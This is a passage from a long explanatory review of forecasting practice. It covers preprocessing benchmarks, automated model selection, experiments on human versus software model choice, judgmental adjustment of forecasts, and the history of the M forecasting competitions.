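With hourly data, a standard exponential smoothing model with a seasonal period of 24 estimates one average daily pattern, so it will forecast Sunday to look like Saturday, however many Sundays are in the history. The automatic search cannot correct this because every model it compares uses the same period.

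### Logarithms, differencing and scaling

The visitors series in the second section showed that taking logarithms can change the model the software selects. It also changes what the forecast means. If the errors are normally distributed on the log scale, converting the forecast back gives the median, not the average. For example, if the standard deviation of the log error is 0.6 at twelve months, a converted forecast of 500 units corresponds to an average of 500 × e^0.18, or about 599. A planner who adds up such forecasts for a thousand products will order about 16% too little. The median minimises absolute error, so whether to use the median or the average depends on the choice of error measure.

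The largest test of such preprocessing choices comes from Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*. They combined four steps, each of which could be on or off:

- a Box–Cox transformation, a family of power transformations that includes the logarithm
- a seasonal difference
- an ordinary difference
- standardising, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation

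That makes 16 pipelines, which they ran with 11 models on 29,000 series from the M4 competition, for about 5.1 million results. The table shows the average MASE for seven of the models. The MLP and Informer are neural networks. This version of Chronos-2 was trained only on artificial series, so it could not have seen the M4 data.

| Model | No preprocessing | Best single pipeline | Box–Cox and both differences | Best pipeline for each series, in hindsight |
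|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.35 | 2.20 | 2.57 | 1.38 |
| Automatic ETS | 2.25 | 2.18 | 27.02 | 1.44 |
| Theta | 2.22 | 2.22 | 29,900 | 1.41 |
| Linear regression | 2.87 | 2.27 | 1.4 × 10³⁷ | 1.48 |
| MLP | 31.88 | 2.21 | 3.80 | 1.13 |
| Informer | 106.75 | 2.25 | 3.70 | 1.14 |
| Chronos-2 (artificial data) | 2.29 | 2.09 | 5.27 | 1.39 |

Without preprocessing, the averages of the 11 models ranged from 2.22 to 106.75. With the best single pipeline for each model, they ranged from 2.09 to 2.53. Much of the apparent difference between models therefore came from how well they handled raw data. Galindo Padilha and colleagues call this structural preprocessing bias. For instance, ARIMA includes differencing, so a benchmark on raw data favours it over a linear regression, which has no such step.

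The best single pipeline improved ETS by 3% and ARIMA by 6% but did not improve Theta, which is fairly reassuring for a firm that uses the automatic routines. The small gain for ETS came from standardising. This shifts and rescales the data, which can alter the search because the resulting negative values normally rule out models with multiplicative components.

The combination of Box–Cox with both kinds of differencing produced the enormous errors. Suppose the transformation is a logarithm and the model overestimates each differenced value by 0.1. Undoing the two differences adds up these errors. Eight quarters ahead, the log forecast for a quarterly series is 1.2 too high, so the forecast itself is 3.3 times what it should be. For an hourly series with a daily cycle, the log forecast 48 hours ahead is 7.2 too high, and the forecast is more than 1,300 times what it should be. Galindo Padilha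 and colleagues applied every pipeline to every series, including series with no seasonal pattern, where differencing mostly amplifies noise. The tests in automatic ARIMA software are meant to prevent unnecessary differencing.

A few extreme forecasts dominate these averages, but sMAPE almost hides them. The linear regression with an average MASE of 10³⁷ had an average sMAPE of 12.2%, against 10.9% with no preprocessing. No series can have an sMAPE above 200%, so a forecast a billion times too high counts about the same as one a hundred times too high. A firm that compared pipelines by sMAPE alone could adopt one that occasionally produces absurd orders.

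The best pipeline also depends on the error measure. For Chronos-2, ordinary differencing lowered the average MASE from 2.29 to 2.09 but raised the mean squared error by about 22%. The squared errors are not scaled, so the series with the largest values dominate the average.

The exact rankings may not hold for the planner's monthly sales, because about 83% of the series were quarterly and none were monthly. Galindo Padilha and colleagues also kept the models' settings fixed to isolate the effect of preprocessing, and tuning them might change which pipeline suits each model.

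Liang, Wang and colleagues (*Beyond Holistic Models*, 2026) found a similar pattern among neural networks that forecast several related series at once. They assembled models from interchangeable parts, ran more than 20,000 evaluations and measured how much of the variation in accuracy each choice explained. Preprocessing explained 66.6% and the network's architecture 8.0%. The length of the input history explained 1.6% overall, but 14.1% among recurrent networks, which read the data one step at a time.

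Nearly all of the preprocessing share, 63.0 points, came from normalisation, which rescales the inputs to the network. Skipping normalisation was one of the options and did much worse than the rest, while the two best methods were almost equally good. The large share therefore mostly reflects how much worse the results were without normalisation. An analyst who already normalises the data has much less to gain from further work on normalisation.

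### How much could choosing for each series gain?

Galindo Padilha and colleagues report that optimising the preprocessing for each series improves accuracy by about 27% to 87%, depending on the model. These figures come from what they call an oracle, which picks whichever of the 16 pipelines has the lowest error on the test data. A forecaster cannot do this, because the test data do not yet exist when the forecast is made. The gains are therefore an upper limit on what any rule for choosing among these pipelines could achieve.

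Picking the best of 16 results produces a gain even when all the pipelines are equally good for a product. If their test errors differed only by independent random variation, with a standard deviation of 20% of the average error, the lowest of the 16 would be about 35% below the average. For some models standardising makes no difference, which leaves eight distinct pipelines, and the lowest of eight would still be about 28% below. A rule that had to choose in advance would gain nothing in this case. In the real data, luck probably explains only part of the reported gains, because some pipelines do suit some series better and errors on the same series are correlated. The oracle results don't show how large that part is.

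The comparison with raw data also inflates the largest gains. Informer's gain is 87%, but using a single pipeline for all series already cuts its average MASE from 106.75 to 2.25, so most of the improvement doesn't require choosing a pipeline for each series.

Choosing the pipeline in hindsight also favours models whose results vary widely between pipelines, because they are more likely to do very well with at least one. With no preprocessing, ETS had the best average rank of the 11 models and the MLP the second worst. With the oracle, the MLP had the best average rank, and ETS was among the worst three. This reversal therefore does not show that a firm should switch to the MLP.

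A fair test would choose a rule using one set of data and evaluate it on another. Galindo Padilha and colleagues have published all their results, together with 40 statistical features of each series, so that others can develop such rules.

### Automating the analyst's own decisions

Hoornweg and Franses show how far a real-time rule can fall short of choices made in hindsight. Capistrán and Timmermann had concluded that the plain average of the experts' forecasts was extremely hard to beat. Hoornweg and Franses asked whether that conclusion depended on decisions that Capistrán and Timmermann had made without testing them: how many experts to include, how long a track record to judge them on, how much weight to give individual records, which starting date to use and which error measure to use. They then wrote an algorithm to make these decisions from past forecast errors, using only information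 available at the time.

The algorithm compared 8,800 combinations of settings for each of five ways of using past horizons and three error measures, or 132,000 in all. The forecasts covered inflation and nominal GDP from the current quarter to four quarters ahead. These are typical errors relative to the plain average, where a figure below 1 is better:

| Choice of settings | Inflation | Nominal GDP |
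|---|---|---|
| Best in hindsight | 0.91–0.97 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Algorithm, in real time | 0.98–1.05 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Worst in hindsight | 1.60–2.09 | 1.30–2.01 |

Choosing the best settings in hindsight would have beaten the plain average by up to 9%. The algorithm did worse than the plain average in nine of ten cases, although Hoornweg and Franses report that it improved on the more elaborate strategies it was built from. It also avoided the worst settings, all of which relied on the single expert with the best recent record. These results are a good reason to use an algorithm to prevent bad decisions, but not to expect it to find the best ones.

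The choice of error measure mattered even within the algorithm. For inflation three quarters ahead, selecting settings by root mean squared error gave a relative root mean squared error of 1.12, while selecting by a median of relative absolute errors gave 1.00. Selecting by the measure the firm cares about therefore gave the larger error in this case, though it gave the smaller one at two quarters ahead.

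Hoornweg and Franses acknowledge that they had to make new untested decisions to automate the old ones. For example, to choose a starting date from the data, they had to decide how many past forecasts to use when comparing dates. This decision affected the forecasts less than the choice of starting date did. For inflation two quarters ahead, forecasts varied by 0.28 percentage points across starting dates and by 0.08 points across the different numbers of past forecasts.

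### Automated pipelines

Systems that automate several stages of forecasting are often called AutoML (automated machine learning). *auto-sktime* (2023) describes one that builds whole pipelines from statistical, machine-learning and neural models. The system uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial based on the results of earlier ones, and it did better than traditional methods on 64 datasets.

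AutoGluon relies more on combining models. It fits a varied set, including automatic ARIMA, ETS, Theta and neural networks, and averages their forecasts with weights chosen on held-back data. Shchur and colleagues leave most tuning of individual models out of the default settings, partly to avoid overfitting the held-back data. On 29 public datasets, with up to four hours for each, AutoGluon had the lowest MASE on 19. It beat automatic ETS on 25 and lost on 4. Against the median of the forecasts from automatic ARIMA, ETS and Theta, it won on 20 and lost on 6, and the median method exceeded the time limit on the other 3.

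This is good evidence for combining many models, though it comes from the package's developers and includes no human analyst. The user still supplies the series, the horizon and the error measure, and lists the variables whose future values are known, such as promotions. The user also picks a preset that trades accuracy against computing time. By default, the package tests its models on only one held-back period as long as the horizon, which would be a single year for the planner's product.

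Presets can have a large effect on accuracy. *TSGym* (2025) compares a new system with two established ones on short-term forecasting. The new system's OWA was 0.872, against 0.95 for AutoGluon and 2.002 for the AutoTS package, which made AutoTS about twice as inaccurate as a seasonally adjusted naive forecast. But the researchers had run AutoTS on its "superfast" setting to save computing time. The result is a reason to be wary of that setting, but it is little evidence of how well AutoTS performs with more time.

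The people who design a search also limit its results. *TRACE-CASH* (Huang, Wu and Tseng, 2026) compared seven search methods on 41 forecasting tasks, giving each method 200 trials per task and picking the winning configuration by MASE on held-back data. All seven searched the same nine model families, which did not include ARIMA or exponential smoothing, so no method could have returned either, however well it suited the data. The paper's own method had the best average rank for MASE, 2.93 out of 7, and random search had the worst, 5.24, but these ranks do not show how much accuracy differed. The best method also depended on the number of trials, since a method that used a language model to suggest configurations was ahead over the first 75 and the new method led only later.

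Liang and colleagues tried to avoid the search altogether. They trained a small network on their benchmark results to predict which of 500 configurations would work best on a new dataset, using a description of the dataset produced by TabPFN, a pre-trained neural model for tables of data. Of the network's top-five recommendations, 98% fell in the best quarter of the candidates. Unlike the oracle in the preprocessing benchmark, this selection rule can be used in practice, because it ranks the configurations before any of them are fitted to the new data. On the M4 data, the chosen models had an OWA of 0.869, against 0.875 for the strongest rival, a neural network called TimeMixer. The chosen models had the lower MASE and TimeMixer had the lower sMAPE, so the winner again depended on the measure. The researchers had restricted the 500 candidates to one simple type of network because their earlier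 analysis showed that adding other types gained almost nothing.

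## Do people choose models or correct forecasts better than the software does?

The benchmarks so far have compared programs with other programs. Researchers have also studied how well people choose models, including whether the model has a trend, and how well they adjust the software's forecasts. The evidence on choosing models comes mostly from laboratory experiments, and the evidence on adjusting forecasts comes mostly from company records.

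### The 2018 selection experiment

*Judgmental selection of forecasting models* (Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues, 2018) compared people with an automatic selection rule on 32 monthly series from the M3 competition. Each series had 60 months of history, the same as the kitchenware planner's, and the researchers hid the next twelve months. The four candidates were exponential smoothing models, with or without a damped trend and with or without an additive seasonal pattern. The automatic rule chose the model with the lowest AIC.

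More than 900 people took part and 693 finished: 487 students, 90 forecasting practitioners, 44 researchers and 72 others. The researchers promised £50 to each of the top 20 and assigned each person at random to one of two tasks. In one, 341 people looked at a chart of the four models' forecasts and picked a model. In the other, 352 people ticked a box if they saw a trend and another if they saw seasonality, and the software drew the forecast from the matching model.

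| Method | MASE | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Model picked at random | 1.104 | 24.5% |
| Lowest AIC | 0.971 | 24.6% |
| Person picks a model | 1.031 | 23.5% |
| Person ticks trend and seasonality | 0.982 | 23.3% |
| Average of all four models | 0.985 | 22.0% |
| All four models, weighted by AIC | 0.931 | 23.4% |
| Average of the two models with the lowest AIC | 0.921 | 23.1% |
| Average of the AIC's choice and one person's choice | 0.930 | 22.9% |
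| Models weighted by the votes of five people | 0.903 | 21.7% |

Measured by MASE, the AIC was more accurate than the people who picked a model and about as accurate as those who ticked the boxes. Measured by percentage error, both groups were more accurate than the AIC.

The choice of trend was where people and the software differed most:

| | Chose a trended model | Chose a seasonal model |
|---|---|---|
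| Lowest AIC | 22% | 47% |
| People picking a model | 49% | 65% |
| People ticking boxes | 54% | 57% |
| Best model in the hidden year | 44% | 44% |

A trended model was best for 14 of the 32 series, but selection by AIC gave one for only 7, so it missed at least half of the trends that would have helped. The stricter AICc, the current default in the R package, would probably have missed more. People instead chose slightly too many trended models and clearly too many seasonal ones. Their share of trended models was close to the 50% that random picking would give, so it doesn't show that they put the trends on the right series. However, their MASE was well below that of random picking, so they must have been responding to something real in the charts.

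The available trends were all damped. The earlier calculation with half the drift showed that a forecast between no trend and a full trend limits the error from a wrong decision. People who add trends too often might do much worse if the trends were straight lines.

### Why the winner depends on the error measure

MASE and percentage error give different weights to the same misses. Suppose two products each sell 100 units a month. Sales of the steady product usually change by 10 units from one month to the next, and sales of the erratic one by 40. Two methods miss by these amounts:

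| | Miss on steady product | Miss on erratic product | Average percentage error | Average MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 10 | 30 | 20% | 0.88 |
| Method Y | 20 | 15 | 17.5% | 1.19 |

Method Y has a lower percentage error but a higher MASE, because a miss of 20 units on the steady product is a large error under MASE.

Percentage error also favours low forecasts, as the die example in the first section showed. Forecasts from the AIC's models were on average 5.9% too high, compared with 1.5% for people who picked a model and 2.5% for people who ticked boxes. The AIC's larger upward bias probably explains part of the people's advantage on percentage error.

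That advantage is somewhat suspect, because even random picking had a slightly lower percentage error than the AIC. The plain average of all four models also beat both groups of people on this measure. For a firm that cares about percentage error, this result supports averaging the models more than asking people to choose one.

### Fewer bad choices, and the gain from mixing

People chose the worst of the four models significantly less often than the AIC did, especially when they ticked boxes. Petropoulos and colleagues had expected people to look at the plotted forecasts and reject any that looked implausible, whereas the AIC measures only how well a model fits past data one month ahead.

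This bears on the second condition for safe delegation, the risk of a very bad forecast, but the worst of four models may not be bad. If the four forecasts for a product are 500, 502, 505 and 507, choosing the worst makes almost no difference. To judge this risk, a firm would need to know how often each method's errors were large enough to cause real losses.

Averaging the AIC's choice with one person's choice cut MASE from 0.971 to 0.930 and beat the AIC alone for 90% of participants. It also narrowed the gap between good and bad judges. Among people who ticked boxes, individual MASEs ranged from 0.882 to 1.196 before averaging and from 0.864 to 1.000 after.

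Most of this gain seems to come from using more than one model rather than from the person's judgment. Averaging the two models with the lowest AIC, which needs no human input, gave a MASE of 0.921, and weighting all four by their AIC gave 0.931.

The five-person groups provide better evidence for human judgement. Each group's forecast weighted the models by votes, so if three people chose the damped trend and two chose no trend, the weights were 60% and 40%. These forecasts had a MASE of 0.903, 2% lower than that of the best automatic mixture. Groups of five almost always beat the AIC's single choice on all the measures, and groups of more than 20 brought no further gain. Using only the most popular model worked less well than weighting by votes, but it still beat the AIC on average.

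A gain of 2% has to justify the labour. Participants took about half an hour for 32 series, or roughly a minute per series. At that rate, five people judging a thousand products would need about 78 hours in total for each round of forecasts. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest using groups only for products that are both important and hard to forecast.

### How far the result carries

Petropoulos and colleagues picked the 32 series by hand so that the AIC found the best of the four models for exactly half of them. Across all 1,428 monthly series in the M3 competition, it found the best model only 36% of the time, against 25% for random picking. They conclude that their sample, if anything, favoured the software. The sample did raise the AIC's success rate, but the size of each miss matters too, and a series chosen because the AIC failed on it could easily have a trend that is obvious to the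 eye. The experiment does not show which effect was larger.

The number of series is a bigger limitation than the number of people. Differences between series accounted for 82% of the variation in MASE, and differences between participants for 0.3%. Another thousand participants would do little to show whether the results hold for other products, and the gap between 0.971 and 0.982 is too small for 32 series to show which is better.

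Expertise made little difference, with practitioners doing significantly better than students only on MASE in the box-ticking task. Showing people the model's fit to the history, or its AIC score, also hardly mattered. But none of the participants knew what the series measured, so practitioners could not use their knowledge of their own trade. The experiment tested whether people choose better models by reading charts than software does by comparing AIC scores.

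The automatic method in the comparison was also a weak one, because it used neither a rolling-origin test nor any of the larger systems that average many models.

### Later experiments on choosing models

Han, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Brain imaging and forecasting*, studied only the choice between exponential smoothing without a trend and with a straight-line trend. They showed 40 students 40 years of history from each of 100 yearly M3 series and hid the next six years. Each student chose between two forecast lines for 50 of the series and said whether there was a trend for the other 50.

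| Method | Chose the more accurate forecast |
|---|---|
| Always no trend | 51% |
| Students choosing between forecast lines | 51.0% |
| Students saying whether there was a trend | 53.5% |
| Lowest AIC | 59% |

The students were barely better than a rule that ignores the data. The AIC did better, though with 100 series its success rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so part of its lead may be luck. When asked whether there was a trend, the students were right for 60% of the series with the strongest trends and 47% of those with the weakest. They did better with upward trends than with downward ones.

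The students had only four seconds to look at each series and up to four more to answer, and a missing answer counted as wrong. Brain recordings showed signs of greater mental effort when students compared forecast lines. Both experiments suggest that forecasting software should ask people about trend and seasonality instead of showing them a list of models, although Han and colleagues did not find a statistically significant difference in forecast accuracy between the tasks.

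De Baets and Harvey (2020), in *Using judgment to select and adjust forecasts from statistical models*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their 191 participants chose the model they thought performed best, and those choices beat the average of the models' forecasts. People did better when the models differed more in quality and when the series were less noisy. In a second experiment, 161 people made their own forecast, saw a model's forecast and could then revise their own. They gave more weight to better models and followed them more readily as they gained experience.

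This is consistent with the strong results for averaging in the 2018 experiment, because averaging works best when the models are about equally good. Suppose two models have independent errors, each with a typical size of 20 units. Their average has a typical error of about 14, so averaging beats choosing either one. If the typical errors are 10 and 30, the average has a typical error of about 16. Someone who picks a single model then does better in squared error only if they pick the better one more than 81% of the time. The participants could see each model's past performance, which makes the better model much easier to pick.

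There is still little evidence on model choice. In their *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues list judgement in model specification among the topics missing from the issue's 21 articles. One of those articles, *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee, 2025), studied a related choice that firms now face. An AI system produced a demand forecast, a planner could accept or revise it, and a supervisor then chose which version to use.

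### Correcting the finished forecast

Firms more often let the software choose the model and then change its forecast by hand, which is called judgemental adjustment. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies that did this. On average, adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction.

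*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an article for practitioners, describes how the four companies worked. They were a pharmaceutical firm, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. The food manufacturer changed 91% of its forecasts. The pharmaceutical firm held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. The retailer's four forecasters faced over 26,000 forecasts a week and changed about 8% of them.

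An earlier version of the main study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), contains the detailed figures. The retailer supplied 84% of the forecasts and left most of them alone, so the evidence on adjustment rests on about 12,900 forecasts. The errors below are for one period ahead, a month for the manufacturers and a week for the retailer:

| Adjustment | Number | Average error: software | Average error: after change | Median error: software | Median error: after change |
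|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The manufacturers' upward changes to the software's forecasts lowered the median error but raised the average error, because a typical change improved the forecast somewhat and a minority made it much worse. About a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction, and another third were in the right direction but too large.

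Upward and downward adjustments together cut the manufacturers' average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin add that a ban on upward changes would have raised the gain to over 20 points, but that figure matches the improvement on downward changes alone. If the gain is spread over all the adjusted forecasts, the numbers in the table give about 9 points, which is still much better than 3.6.

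The most likely cause of the bad upward changes is optimism. People who plan a promotion expect it to succeed, and enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing add to their optimism. People seem to have made some adjustments only to show that they had done some work. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings tend to change more of the forecasts that come up early and approve later ones with less scrutiny as they tire.

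The retailer's results have a different explanation. Its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover nearly all likely demand and calling it a forecast. If the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550 to avoid running out. That figure is biased as a forecast of expected sales, but it may have been a reasonable stock level. Nobody could tell whether it was, because the retailer had never decided what risk of running out to accept.

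Forecasters let targets for product availability influence their forecasts even when they try not to. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, tested 313 people, more than 85% of them experienced forecasters. A high target pushed their forecasts up, particularly during promotions. A firm that wants unbiased forecasts could withhold the target from the people who adjust them.

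### Was the software any good?

People have more to correct when the software is poor. The systems in the four companies were far from best practice, and nobody had tuned them properly. At the retailer, the naive forecast had a lower average error than the software, whether people raised, lowered or left alone the software's forecasts. The companies also gave their software little data. One never used demand data more than three years old, and some models had only the last six months, too little to estimate a yearly pattern.

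The manufacturers' downward changes can't be dismissed in this way, since they beat the naive forecast as well as the software, with an average error of 26.6% against 41.4%. The study shows that planners improved on the software their companies had, but a well-tuned automatic system would have left them less room for improvement.

Adjustments also worked better when they continued the latest movement in sales. Such adjustments cut the median error by 6 percentage points after a rise and 12 points after a fall, while adjustments against the latest movement made little difference. The researchers suspect that the event behind the adjustment, such as a promotion, had already begun to affect sales and carried on into the next period, so the result doesn't mean that planners should extrapolate trends more boldly.

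### Rules for using the adjustments

Since the mistakes are systematic, a firm can correct for them. The 2006 version of the study tested several rules on held-out data. One rule applied only half of each adjustment. At the retailer, this lowered the average error after upward adjustments from 47.7% to 38.5%, but raised it after downward adjustments from 23.6% to 27.8%.

A simple model shows why. Suppose events that the software doesn't know about move sales by a typical 50 units, and the planner's estimate of each effect has its own error, unrelated to the effect. These are the expected squared errors when the firm applies different shares of the adjustment:

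| Typical error in the planner's estimate | No adjustment | Half | Full | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 2,500 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 50% |
| 25 units | 2,500 | 781 | 625 | 80% |

The best share of the adjustment to apply is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the typical size of the effect and e is the typical error in the planner's estimate. When e equals s, the full adjustment is no better on average than none, and applying half of it cuts the squared error by half. When the estimate is accurate, halving the adjustment removes part of a useful correction. Upward changes at the retailer resembled the first case, with an added optimistic bias, and downward changes resembled the second.

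A firm can estimate the share by comparing its past adjustments with the sales that followed. The researchers did this with a separate regression for each company and direction of adjustment, which also reweighted the software's forecast. At the retailer, the error was 27.4% for upward adjustments and 18.9% for downward ones, the lowest of all the rules.

Dropping the smallest half of the adjustments left the retailer's error on upward changes almost the same and increased the error in the other three cases. Many small downward changes were in the right direction. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments* advises forecasters to avoid small changes, which makes sense as a way to save time, but it would not have improved these companies' forecasts.

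Halving an adjustment is different from averaging two independent forecasts, because the planner has already seen the software's figure. When a firm has an independent human forecast, *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts* (Harvey, 2005) recommends taking a plain average of that forecast and the software's instead of using judgement to combine them.

### Newer field evidence

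The most recent large analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), is less encouraging than the 2009 study. It pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of the products, with large differences between datasets. Downward changes usually helped, especially large ones, and upward changes were again more likely to do harm.

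The researchers also found only weak evidence that planners were using information the algorithm lacked, and planners often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. These findings undermine the main argument for adjustment. A statistical correction for the planners' usual biases improved the adjusted forecasts, as in the earlier study.

*Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023), a retail field experiment, found that people added most to machine-learning forecasts when the horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and least when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. The four-company study measured only next-period forecasts, so it may understate what people can contribute to a forecast several months ahead, where a mistaken trend does the most harm.

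Larger systems leave people less time for each forecast. In *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) studied how planners at a major European retailer changed AI-generated forecasts. The data covered 30 million daily forecasts for individual products and stores, according to the university KLU's account of the study, *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*. In that account, Khosrowabadi says the key is helping planners decide when to intervene.

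### When a person knows something the software does not

Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* gives a supplier strike, a weather event and a competitor's supply problems as examples of special events that can justify changing the forecast. OTexts advises against adjusting a forecast to fix a pattern the model seems to have missed, because people tend to see patterns in noise.

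The kitchenware planner would also be justified in changing the forecast, knowing that the product had reached the retailer's last store. Lowering the twelfth month's forecast from 560 units to about 500 is a fairly large downward correction, the kind that has worked best in company data.

Even good information can be hard to use. Harvey lists conditions that make adjustment more likely to succeed: the person knows the field, breaks the problem into parts and keeps records of past adjustments, and other people also estimate the size of the change. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to document the reasons for adjustments, but Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Without a record of the reasons, a firm cannot learn, for example, that its promotions usually add 80 units rather than the 150 marketing expects.

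It is usually better to include recurring events in the model. A firm that runs six promotions a year can add them as an explanatory variable and let the software estimate their effect. Fahimnia and colleagues cite an experiment by De Baets and Harvey in which forecasters received statistical forecasts that already included the effect of promotions, so they no longer had to estimate it from memory. This almost eliminated their bias and reduced their random error by 20%.

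Software cannot learn the effect of an unprecedented event from past data. The COVID-19 pandemic was an extreme case, since experts forecasting economic growth for 2020 knew about the lockdowns before official statistics showed their effect. *Incorporating judgment in forecasting models in times of crisis* describes a way to use such knowledge without discarding the model. The method adds the expert's forecast to the data as one more observation, refits the model with an extra term that lets the path bend, and averages the new model's forecast with the expert's. It worked well for growth in 12 countries in 2020, and did better than averaging the expert's forecast with the original model's.

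## How have automatic systems done in forecasting competitions?

In a forecasting competition, the organisers release the history of a set of series, hold back the latest values, and score each entrant's forecasts against those values. The 2018 selection experiment had 32 series and four models, whereas competitions have had up to 100,000 series and dozens of methods. The best known are the M competitions, named after Spyros Makridakis, the forecasting researcher who has run them since 1982.

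### The dispute over the analyst's skill

In the 1970s many statisticians expected a skilled analyst to forecast better than a program. Hyndman, in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, quotes Gwilym Jenkins saying in 1974 that "model building is best done by the human brain". Jenkins had helped create the Box–Jenkins method, the standard way to build an ARIMA model by hand. The analyst studies plots of the series and of its correlation with its own past, chooses the model's orders, estimates the parameters and checks the errors for leftover patterns, starting again if any remain.

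Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared forecasting methods on 111 series in 1979, and simple methods beat the ARIMA models. When they presented the results to the Royal Statistical Society, Chris Chatfield suspected that such findings were "more likely to depend on the skill of the analyst" than on the sample of series, and added that Makridakis and Hibon were more comfortable with simple procedures than with Box–Jenkins. They replied that Chatfield should read some of the psychological literature on bias.

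Chatfield's criticism had some merit, because one person had run every method. The first M competition avoided this problem by having experts run the methods they knew. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) consider it the first true time series competition, because the researchers running earlier studies had supplied all the methods themselves.

*The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) describes a competition in which seven experts ran 24 methods on up to 1,001 series, forecasting six years, eight quarters or 18 months ahead. Box–Jenkins modelling took more than an hour per series on average, so its expert covered only 111 series, about three weeks of full-time work. A Bayesian method took about five minutes of a person's time per series. The other 22 methods ran with no human intervention.

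On those 111 series, the hand-built ARIMA models ranked 0.09 places worse on average, out of 24, than exponential smoothing without a trend on seasonally adjusted data. A gap had to exceed 0.36 places to be statistically significant, so the analyst's work brought no measurable gain on average. The risk of very bad forecasts is harder to judge, because the organisers left a few series with percentage errors above 1,000% out of the average percentage and squared errors.

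The 1982 competition also tested whether including a trend improves forecasts. The experts ran exponential smoothing on seasonally adjusted data, with and without a straight-line trend, on all 1,001 series. Out of 21 methods, the version with a trend ranked 1.04 places better on yearly data and 0.27 better on quarterly data, but 0.15 worse on monthly data. All three differences were statistically significant, but they cancelled out almost exactly over the whole collection. A year's growth is usually large compared with the noise, while a month's growth is often too small to estimate well.

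Robert McLaughlin, a forecasting practitioner, gave a harsher assessment in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983). On the 68 monthly series in the smaller sample, the best of 15 models had 38% less error than the naive forecast. Once McLaughlin adjusted the naive forecast for seasonality, only six of the 15 beat it, so most of the models' success on monthly data came from getting the seasonal pattern right.

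### Replacing the Box–Jenkins analyst

Since an hour of expert work per series had produced forecasts no more accurate than exponential smoothing, researchers asked whether software could build the ARIMA models as well as an expert. *The accuracy of extrapolation methods; an automatic box–jenkins package sift* (Hill and Fildes, 1984) tested an automatic procedure on the same 111 series and found its accuracy comparable to that of the full manual method. This comes close to the test of safe delegation in the first section, because the software and the analyst used the same data and the same family of models, but it covers only average accuracy.

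In *The M‐competition with a fully automatic box–jenkins procedure* (1984), Libert used another automatic program to model all 1,001 series, which no analyst had managed to do by hand. Libert recommended the program for short horizons when the user does not want to intervene in the modelling.

Later comparisons had similar results. *Forecasting using automatic identification procedures* (1989) compared automatic methods with experts and concluded that the software had reached the level of competent modellers. *A comparison of Box-Jenkins and objective methods* (1994) used series that textbook authors had modelled by hand. Many automatic criteria did as well as the textbook authors or better, although the software often chose different orders. Textbook authors tend to pick series that suit the method they are teaching, so this comparison probably favoured the humans.

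The choice of ARMA orders may not matter much. According to *ARMA models and the Box-Jenkins methodology* (1997), three small fixed models could forecast more accurately than models tailored to each series with the Box–Jenkins method. If so, choosing the orders carefully gains little, whether the analyst or the software does it, and the decision is easy to leave to the software.

### M2, the test of expert knowledge

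Critics of the first M competition objected that forecasters in practice know things that are not in the data, such as a machine breakdown or a coming strike at a competitor. *The M2-competition* (1993) describes a contest that let experts use such information. Five forecasters received 29 monthly series, 23 from four companies and six from the wider economy. They forecast 15 months ahead, from October to December of the following year, and did so again a year later with new data. They could combine statistical methods with their own judgement and ask the companies for any additional information.

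The forecasters also received an analysis of their first-round errors before the second round, according to the *M2 competition* page from MOFC, the organisers' research centre. To protect the companies, the organisers multiplied each company's figures by a constant, which hides the scale of sales but not the growth or seasonal pattern.

The additional information made little or no difference to the results, which matched those of the earlier contests. Makridakis and colleagues report in their 2020 review that exponential smoothing beat ARIMA in the 1979 study and in the first two M competitions.

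M2 is the most direct test of experts against automatic methods, but it is small. Each forecaster made two rounds of forecasts for 29 series, or 58 sets in all. If an expert's true chance of beating the software on a series were 60%, the measured share would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points even if the series were unrelated, so the advantage could easily go undetected. Chatfield praised the design but felt that the forecasters still had less access to the companies than an insider would. They had to send their questions through an intermediary, whereas the kitchenware planner can ask the sales team directly. M2 is therefore good evidence that outside experts add little, but weaker evidence about people who work in the business.

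### M3, a contest between programs

By the time of the third competition, M3, whose results Makridakis and Hibon published in 2000, several software companies were selling automatic forecasting programs. M3 had 3,003 yearly, quarterly, monthly and other series. The lower part of the table covers procedures run on the same data after the contest. MASE here compares each error with the error of a forecast that repeats the value from the same season a year earlier.

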